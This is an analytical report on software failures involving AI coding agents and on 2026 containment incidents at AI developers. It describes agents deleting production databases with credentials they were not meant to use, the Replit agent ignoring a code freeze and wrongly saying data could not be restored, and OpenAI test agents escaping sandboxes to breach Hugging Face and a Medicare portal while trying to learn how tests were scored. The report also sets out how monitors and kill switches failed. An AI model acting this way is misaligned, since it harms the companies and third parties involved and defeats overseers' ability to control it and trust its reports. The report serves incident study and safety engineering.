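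In Atlassian's survey, only 15% of engineers and 25% of leaders were very confident that they could reconstruct the reasoning behind an AI-assisted decision six months later. This is consistent with intent debt being common, and with Ullrich and colleagues' study, in which practitioners did not document their prompts. Being unable to reconstruct the reasoning would also make repair harder, because an engineer who has to undo part of a change needs to know what the change was meant to achieve.

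Atlassian does not say how many people would be very confident about a decision made without AI. Teams forgot the reasons for their decisions long before 2025, and if the figure for human decisions is also 20%, AI has made little difference. The figure also leaves out people who were only fairly confident. Atlassian has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem, since it proposes a shared record of agents' work as the remedy. The engineers' figure is lower than the leaders' and is probably the better guide, because engineers would usually be the ones reconstructing the reasons.

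A company could measure this ability by picking ten AI-assisted changes from six months ago and asking the responsible teams to explain them. Teams that can explain nine of the ten would have good reason to be confident, regardless of their survey answers.

### DORA's surveys of 2024 and 2025

DORA's annual surveys cover more people and ask about delivery in more detail. In its 2024 report, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used AI more tended instead to have higher throughput. Harvey and DeBellis report that these teams still tended to have lower stability, meaning more failures or unplanned repairs.

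| DORA's survey | Throughput with more AI | Stability with more AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Lower (1.5% for 25% more adoption) | Lower (7.2% for 25% more adoption) |
| 2025 | Higher | Lower |

The 2024 percentages describe DORA's combined measure of stability, so a 7.2% fall does not mean that 7.2% more releases fail. DORA reported the 2025 results as standardised effects, which are on a different scale, so the two surveys cannot show whether the link with instability grew or shrank.

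Harvey and DeBellis attribute the change in throughput to people, teams and tools learning where AI is useful. That is plausible, because the tools improved a good deal between the two surveys. But DORA does not follow the same teams from year to year, and the comparison group has changed. By 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work, so the few who didn't may have had unusual jobs or unusually restrictive employers. If their teams also deliver slowly, AI will look better in 2025 than in 2024 without having changed anyone's speed.

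Harvey and DeBellis also say the results confirm DORA's theory that AI speeds up development and so exposes weak testing and slow feedback later in the process. The theory fits the 2025 results well but the 2024 results less well. In 2024, both throughput and stability were lower with AI, and extra releases cannot explain failures among teams that were releasing less. Larger changes might explain both years. DORA suggested in 2024 that AI was making changes bigger, and a release with more code is more likely to fail even if the team releases no more often.

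Both surveys linked AI use with instability, two years running, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they share some weaknesses. The same person reports on AI use and on failures, and someone who pays close attention to one may notice more of the other. Teams with unreliable software might also turn to AI for help with repairs, in which case instability would lead to AI use. Faros and Cortex also found more incidents, using automatic records that avoid the first problem. The agreement between these sources is better evidence that instability has risen alongside AI use than any one of them alone, but none of them shows how much of the rise AI caused.

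### Leaders who blame AI for incidents

Undo, which sells debugging software, surveyed 300 engineering leaders, and 81% reported an AI-linked incident in the previous six months. This figure is not evidence that AI has made software less reliable.

When AI helps write much of a company's code, it will be linked to many of the company's incidents even if it makes none of them more likely. Suppose AI helps with half of all changes, and those changes are as risky as the rest. Each incident then has a 50% chance of involving AI. If a company has three incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³), which is above Undo's figure.

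The same figure could arise even if AI made changes safer. Suppose AI-assisted changes were half as likely as others to cause an incident. They would then account for a third of incidents, and a company with four incidents would still have an 80% chance that at least one involved AI (1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.80). The share of leaders who can recall such an incident depends heavily on how many incidents companies have and how widely they use AI, so it is almost useless for measuring the risk that AI adds.

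Leaders are also poorly placed to say what caused an incident. They often hear about it in a summary, after engineers have traced the fault. "Linked to AI" could mean that an agent deleted data, that AI wrote the faulty line, or only that the developer had an assistant open. Because AI is getting so much attention, people may blame it for faults that came from a vague requirement or a missing test. The survey isn't necessarily false, but Undo has a reason to ask about incidents in a way that produces a high number, since companies that fear AI-written bugs are likely to want better debugging tools.

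To estimate AI's effect, Undo would have needed to ask how many AI-assisted changes and how many other changes each company had released, and how many incidents resulted from each kind. Few leaders could answer from memory, so the figures would have to come from records. The survey does suggest that most engineering leaders have seen something go wrong that they attribute to AI, which may affect how much they let agents do. A published investigation that traces an outage to its cause is much stronger evidence of what went wrong than a leader's recollection, though only for that outage.

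## Production failures involving AI tools

Four failures between July 2025 and April 2026 have public accounts detailed enough to compare. The useful points of comparison are what the AI did, which control was missing, whether careful teams used that control before AI, how people noticed the failure, and what they could restore. The accounts come from founders, cloud providers, anonymous employees and leaked documents, and nearly everyone involved had a reason to put the blame elsewhere. Incidents during AI developers' own tests raise separate questions about containment.

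### A database deleted during a code freeze

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent deleted his production database. SFist (2025) describes screenshots Lemkin posted in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

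The agent could reach the live data because Replit did not automatically separate the development and production databases. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent in development should never be able to delete production data. Software teams separated the two long before coding agents existed, so that a mistake during development would destroy only test data. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. A team can also enforce a freeze by revoking permission to make changes, so that a command to delete the database fails even if the agent ignores instructions.

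The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which lists database changes as covered by a rollback, so the correct answer was available. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

That false statement is a reason to distrust the agent's other explanations too. A language model asked to explain an action will produce a plausible account, which need not match what led to the action. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent rated its own behaviour at 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe, though the data turned out to be recoverable. A log of the agent's commands would be much better evidence of what happened than its description of panic.

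Replit responded with measures that do not depend on the agent following instructions more reliably. It made the separation of development and production databases automatic, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent but the agent cannot make them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a first-hand account, *An AI Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own first-hand account in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

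They agree on the main steps. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when a login credential didn't match. The agent then found an API token, which works as a password for programs, in a file on the user's machine. It used the token to send Railway a request to delete the volume that stored the production database. Railway's system carried out the request at once. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

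Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no warning that it could also delete data. He claims that every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Both companies' accounts describe a token that could do far more than manage domains. The rule that each person or program should have only the access its job requires long predates coding agents. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, also questions PocketOS's decision to store the token with its code.

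Railway's API, its interface for programs, also had no delay before deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately and offered no undo. Railway had designed the API for release scripts, which do the same thing on every run. A script that adds domains only adds domains, however powerful its token, so the excess access did no harm while only scripts used the API. But an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another way around it and use whatever token it finds. This is a clear case of practice lagging because the nature of the work changed, rather than its volume.

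The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene, but Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which let the repair begin early. According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, and the newest backup he could reach was three months old. PocketOS restored that backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers at their counters, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

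Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set any up, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible, and during that time the extra backups didn't help the rental companies. A provider that had rehearsed this kind of recovery could have told Crane within minutes what it could restore and roughly how long it would take.

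### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire's summary, the report relied on four people familiar with the matter and put the interruption at 13 hours. Several employees said it was the second disruption in recent months to involve an AI tool. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

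Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a wrongly assigned set of permissions). It argues the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. The outage affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. The company has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

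These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's rebuttal calls the interruption brief, but does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment or give a different figure for the length of the outage. The Financial Times had included Amazon's "user error" explanation in its original story. The accounts do disagree about the second incident, which Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* connects with Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial is therefore about where in the company the failure happened, and leaves open whether an AI tool contributed to it.

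Two common controls, narrow permissions and a second person's approval, seem to have been missing. Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards, which suggests it had not been required for this change. Neither side has explained how engineers noticed the failure or mentioned lost data. The lack of customer inquiries is consistent with a small impact, although customers who couldn't see their spending may just have tried again the next day.

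### Amazon's retail outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, shoppers could not reach the checkout or see their account details or product prices for about six hours. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, puts the losses at 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

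Amazon discussed the outages at an operations meeting on 10 March. A briefing note quoted by Futurism listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. Fortune (2026) reported that CNBC and the Financial Times saw documents that originally cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

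The deletion is hard to interpret because Amazon may have removed something embarrassing, or a manager may have corrected an early guess once engineers knew more about the causes. The remark about safeguards is more informative because it describes the company's general practices and could be true whatever caused any particular outage. Roytburg, citing CNBC's reporting, writes that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, made the same admission in his note to staff. His admission is unusually direct evidence that engineering practice lagged behind AI adoption, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

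Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company's statement and the briefing note can both be right, because a change an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if the engineer writes every line.

Here the AI advised a person and did not need access to the live system. Engineers followed outdated documentation long before AI, but someone who opens an old wiki page can often see when a colleague last edited it. An AI tool's answer may omit the date and be worded as confidently as one based on current instructions. The engineer presumably asked because they didn't know the answer, so they would have found it hard to spot a wrong one. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty judging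 which of a computer's decisions to reject.

Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. They therefore lacked a limit on how far one mistake could spread, such as releasing a change to a small share of customers first, which was also common practice before AI.

After the outages, some reports claimed that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports Amazon's denial and describes internal documents that set out 90 days of stricter checks on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV lists the requirements as review by two people, use of an internal documentation and approval tool, and automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. As reported, these requirements apply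 to any change to the covered systems, whether or not AI helped write it. Amazon's denial of special rules for engineers who use AI is therefore consistent with the stricter checks.

### Outages without AI as the stated cause

The larger of Amazon's two March outages probably had nothing to do with AI. According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage happened because someone released a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process that Amazon already had. On the reported figures, that outage accounted for 98% of the orders lost in the two (6.3 ÷ 6.42). The documents link Amazon's assistant Q to the 2 March outage, so if Amazon is right that AI played a part in only one incident, it was the smaller one.

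On 20 October 2025, AWS had a much wider failure than the loss of Cost Explorer in one region. University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) reports that it disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat, Reddit and other services, and that Reuters called it the biggest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's account of AWS's incident summary, the outage began with DynamoDB, AWS's database service. The system that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB on the network failed, and the problem spread to AWS's rented servers and to the service that distributes traffic among them.

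The Pragmatic Engineer adds that AWS's summary did not explain why the repair took so long. The Register blamed the departure of staff who knew the systems thoroughly, though this was a journalist's interpretation and not a finding by AWS. If it is right, comprehension debt can prolong an outage even when AI has written none of the code.

The closest parallel to PocketOS comes from 2024, when Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Members could not see their balances for a few weeks, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*. UniSuper's data existed in more than one Google region, but the deletion removed all of it. A second copy protects well against disk failure, but very little against a deletion that reaches both copies. The fund had also kept backups elsewhere.

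| Case | What the AI did | Missing control | How people noticed | What they restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a production database | Separate development and production databases | The user found out while working with the agent | The data, despite the agent's advice |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and recreated a live environment | Narrow permissions and a second approval | Unclear | The service, after a reported 13 hours |
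| Amazon retail, 2 March 2026 | Gave an engineer inaccurate advice | A limit on how far one error spreads | Unclear | The service, but not the lost orders |
| Amazon retail, 5 March 2026 | No reported part | An approval process, which someone skipped | Unclear | The service, after about six hours, but not the lost orders |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted the storage that held the production database | A narrow token, delayed deletion and backups out of its reach | The founder knew within ten minutes | A three-month-old copy, and later all the data |

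The four AI cases could all have been prevented by controls that were familiar before AI but were missing. The detection column is the weakest because companies tend to publish much less about how long a failure went unnoticed than about what broke and what they have fixed.

### Why wide access costs more with agents

An agent that is as careful as an engineer can still cause more damage with the same permissions, because it does more tasks. Suppose each mistakenly sends a destructive command once in 10,000 tasks. An engineer who does 2 tasks a day over 250 working days has about a 5% chance of at least one accident in a year (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Agents that do 50 tasks a day between them have a 71% chance over the same period (1 − 0.9999¹²⁵⁰⁰). A company that gave engineers broad permissions for years without an accident may therefore have avoided one because they did so few tasks.

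Abdelwahab adds that agents take more steps, act on an interpretation of the task that can drift, and often don't distinguish production from staging as a person would. If so, their error rate per task is higher as well. That argument serves Railway's interests by moving attention from the company's interface to the agent, but Railway also changed the interface.

Written instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it. If they stop nine out of ten destructive commands, the agents in the example still have about a 12% chance of an accident each year. Instructions can also fail to cover a case. PocketOS's agent wrote afterwards that it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covered commands in git, the software that tracks changes to code, and not requests to delete a storage volume. A person would see that the same caution applies, but a rule that depends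 on that judgment gives weak protection. Crane concludes that the limits belong in tokens and interfaces, where a program cannot ignore them. He adds that restrictions in an agent's own software can also fail, and cites a bug that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged in December 2025, in a mode that was supposed to keep the agent from making changes.

Backups reduce the damage only if the mistake that deletes the data cannot also delete them. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing its database and a 1% chance of losing its backup. If the two losses are independent, the company will lose both about once in 10,000 years. If one command deletes both, the company will lose both about once in a century, as often as it would lose the database without a backup.

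Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours, including those made through the API, and also delays deleting backups. Tom's Hardware reads the company's explanation as an admission of some responsibility. The delay will help most when people notice a failure quickly. PocketOS's customers rent out cars on Saturdays, so they would have noticed in time. At a company that closes for the weekend, an agent could delete a volume on Friday afternoon and the 48 hours would run out on Sunday. If an agent deleted only the records of customers who had not booked for a year, the loss might go unnoticed for much longer.

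### "User error" or "AI error"

Amazon calls the Cost Explorer outage user error because a misconfigured role could cause the same failure with any tool. That is true, but the failure could still be more frequent with some tools than with others. Suppose engineers and an agent have the same excessive permissions, and the engineers wrongly delete a live environment once in 100,000 tasks and the agent once in 1,000. The permissions make all these deletions possible, but using the agent makes them a hundred times as frequent. User error would be the better description if the agent's rate were no higher than the engineers', but nobody has published either rate.

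Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its permissions had been narrower. If the Financial Times' account is accurate, a person with the same permissions would probably have been less likely to cause the outage, because an experienced engineer would hesitate to rebuild a live environment to solve an ordinary problem. By this reasoning, both the permissions and the agent were causes. Amazon understandably prefers to name the permissions, since it sells Kiro to customers, as GeekWire notes. The Financial Times' sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how much they saw or whether they disagreed with the company's AI policy.

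Amazon goes further with the retail incident and says its cause was "unrelated to AI", although the engineer had followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice. The statement makes sense only if "cause" means the decision to act and the weak safeguards that let the error spread. If accurate advice would have led the engineer to do something else, the advice was one of the causes, alongside the outdated wiki. Amazon has a point about the coverage, since by its account the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims while other outlets kept repeating them. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, is less sympathetic and sees a shift from "informing" to "coping" across the company's two rebuttals, of 20 February and 11 March.

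Crane blames Railway more than Cursor for the deletion of PocketOS's database, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The Daily WTF also faults PocketOS. The deletion required a token the agent could reach, permissions far wider than the token's purpose, an interface that deleted immediately, and an agent that used all of this without asking. If any one of these had been missing, the database would have survived or PocketOS could have restored it quickly. Dividing the blame into percentages that add up to 100 makes little sense, because each party could have prevented the whole loss alone.

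The label still affects what a company does next. Managers who call a failure user error may retrain the user and leave the permissions unchanged, while those who call it AI error may wait for a better model. Crane was already paying for what he describes as the industry's flagship model. A better one might make such mistakes rarer, but its access will still determine how much damage a mistake can do.

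### From cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen in a particular way. In the PocketOS case, an agent working on something else found a forgotten token and used it to delete production data. The mechanism isn't limited to one product. Replit's agent also deleted a database, and Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI deleted the files of a man who was only trying it out.

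Reported cases can't show how often such failures happen, however many are collected, because the public hears about only some of them. Suppose that in one year engineers wrongly delete 200 production databases and agents delete 20. If the press reports 1% of the engineers' deletions and half of the agents', readers will see 2 stories about engineers and 10 about agents, although engineers deleted ten times as many databases. Comparing the risks also requires knowing how much work each group did. If agents did only 1% of the work on live systems and engineers did the rest, agents would have wrongly deleted databases about ten times as often per task.

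Which failures become public also depends on who is in a position to report them. Lemkin and Crane are founders who could post about their losses without asking anyone, and journalists want to see Amazon's internal documents. A bank whose agent deleted a table and restored it within the hour would have little reason to tell anyone. The public almost never hears about cases where an access token with narrow permissions stopped an agent, so collections of failures are a poor guide to how well the controls work.

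Some entries in public incident databases are also wrong or incomplete. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident monitor whose entries carry AI-written summaries. Its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists "permanent data loss" as the harm, although Lemkin recovered his data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss and the deletion of all backups, as the incident appeared before Railway's recovery. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) presents inadequate review of AI-generated code as the established cause of the retail outages and lists AWS among the affected services, both of which Amazon denies.

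A count of these entries would include three serious harms from AI coding tools, two with the lost data still recorded as missing and one with a disputed cause. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS is better in this respect because it mentions that Railway helped recover the data. Entries written in the first days of an incident are likely to overstate the loss and understate the doubt about its cause. Correcting them matters as much for researchers who count incidents as for the companies involved.

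A company can learn from these incidents without knowing how often they happen. It can search its machines for tokens that could delete production data. It can also delete a test database through every interface its agents can reach and check whether the backups survive.

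## Failures of containment and detection at AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models also had failures in 2026, during their own training and testing. Containment means keeping an agent within the systems it is supposed to use, usually by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In the three best-documented incidents, agents entered other organisations' systems without permission, and the developers took from nine days to at least twelve weeks to find out. The accounts of these incidents date detection more fully than most reports of production failures at software users.

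### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in these tests reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 workers of its dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters, or groups of connected machines.

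In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass without doing the task.

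Faulty tests contributed, as they had to the misleading benchmark scores OpenAI found earlier. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so each was on average about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other tasks ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times:

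- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to one of these tests, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage in an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions.

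After fixing the vulnerability, OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Fixing the vulnerability and locking out the intruder is often enough after a human break-in, but OpenAI had started more agents on the same kind of test, with the same reasons to look for a way out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance, although responders had come across it on 27 June.

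### How OpenAI learned of the attack

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to the blogger Dubach, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they had entered production. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

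OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on 19 July about agents that were attacking its own research infrastructure. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after it was attacked. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore not identified the attack on Hugging Face. Staff recognised it by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which was possible because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and investigated it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives a similar account, citing people familiar with the investigation.

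The internal part of this timeline relies largely on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and mostly studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

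OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that embarrass it, but there may have been other warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that in June, moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that agents had been using to communicate. Researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, and inferred that employees had learned of it and shut the agents down. The evidence is indirect, but if the inference is right, outsiders may have noticed OpenAI's agents before the company did in that case too.

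### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching records of its own security tests for unplanned internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

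In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, harmful code that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and contacted the organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

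Spot checks would probably have missed these six runs, which were about one in every 23,500 runs. Someone who read a random 1% of the records would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and would have had to read about 39% for a 95% chance. Testing beforehand whether the machines could reach the internet would have taken much less work, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

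### From a Medicare portal to a public mailbox

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test, and the portal had blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

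TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' past activity, and told the government on 10 September. OpenAI had missed the breach for 54 days, and it then took another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had far more records to search than Anthropic, but it could have sent a preliminary warning while it checked the details.

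Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next through documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and security staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

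### Intervals from event to disclosure

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 to 13 July | April at the earliest | 18 June |
| Developer found out | 20 July | 24 July | 11 August |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July | 27 July, with one organisation not yet reached by 30 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | 24 September, by the Australian government |
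| Event to discovery | 9 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 54 days |
| Discovery to notification | Same day | 3 days | 30 days |
| Notification to the developer's or government's disclosure | 1 day | 3 days | 14 days |
| First response | OpenAI stopped the tests and began rebuilding the affected systems | Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests | Services Australia secured the portal, and the government set up a taskforce |

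The range for Anthropic allows for any day in April. Dates in the Medicare case can differ by a day between sources because of the time difference.

Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review begun after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, both might have stayed hidden for longer. The intervals are therefore a poor guide to how long such incidents usually last, because they exclude incidents that remain undiscovered.

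### Pauses, and faster ways to stop

OpenAI also had trouble stopping its agents completely. It halted the tests on 20 July but did not report until 23 July that all work with that family of research models had stopped. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version. OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume.

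For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. That headline links the pause to agents that had probed government websites, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says OpenAI's incident report links it to the September escape. TechSpot also reports that the kill switch failed.

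OpenAI paused its frontier model training for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. Several ways out had evidently remained after two months of work since July, and OpenAI says it then closed them.

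OpenAI also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding their activity from its monitors. This assurance doesn't cover routes that are difficult to use, or those where the monitors would detect the activity but staff might not act on it. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

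In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a system that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, if Control Room fails, frontier research models cannot run until it works again. In July, Control Room could have cut the shutdown from days to seconds. OpenAI took nine days to recognise the attack, and Control Room would have shortened that delay only if a monitor had ordered the stop, which the system allows.

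OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring had previously focused on internal coding rather than research runs. The claim is plausible, but detecting a known incident is easier than detecting a new one. False alarms also take time to check. If a company starts 20,000 agents and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have 20 false alarms to check. At 30 minutes each, that takes ten hours, and tired responders may start to dismiss alerts. On 27 June, the alert worked, but staff let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

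AI developers have paused some work but have not halted development altogether. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released new models on 17 November. It also reports that Anthropic delayed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of building a model, and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Employees of both companies had told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them, but neither company has committed to doing so.

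### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Insider reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, including training runs. A safety case for the July tests would have needed three claims that were false: that agents could not reach the internet, that staff would notice if they did, and that staff could stop them in time.

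The requirement will therefore help only if someone tries to disprove the claims, as OpenAI's teams of agents did in September. Otherwise a safety case can record a mistaken belief, such as Anthropic's belief that its test machines were offline. Anthropic was confident enough of this to tell the models.

Outside evaluators could do some of that testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to some of OpenAI's internal models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.

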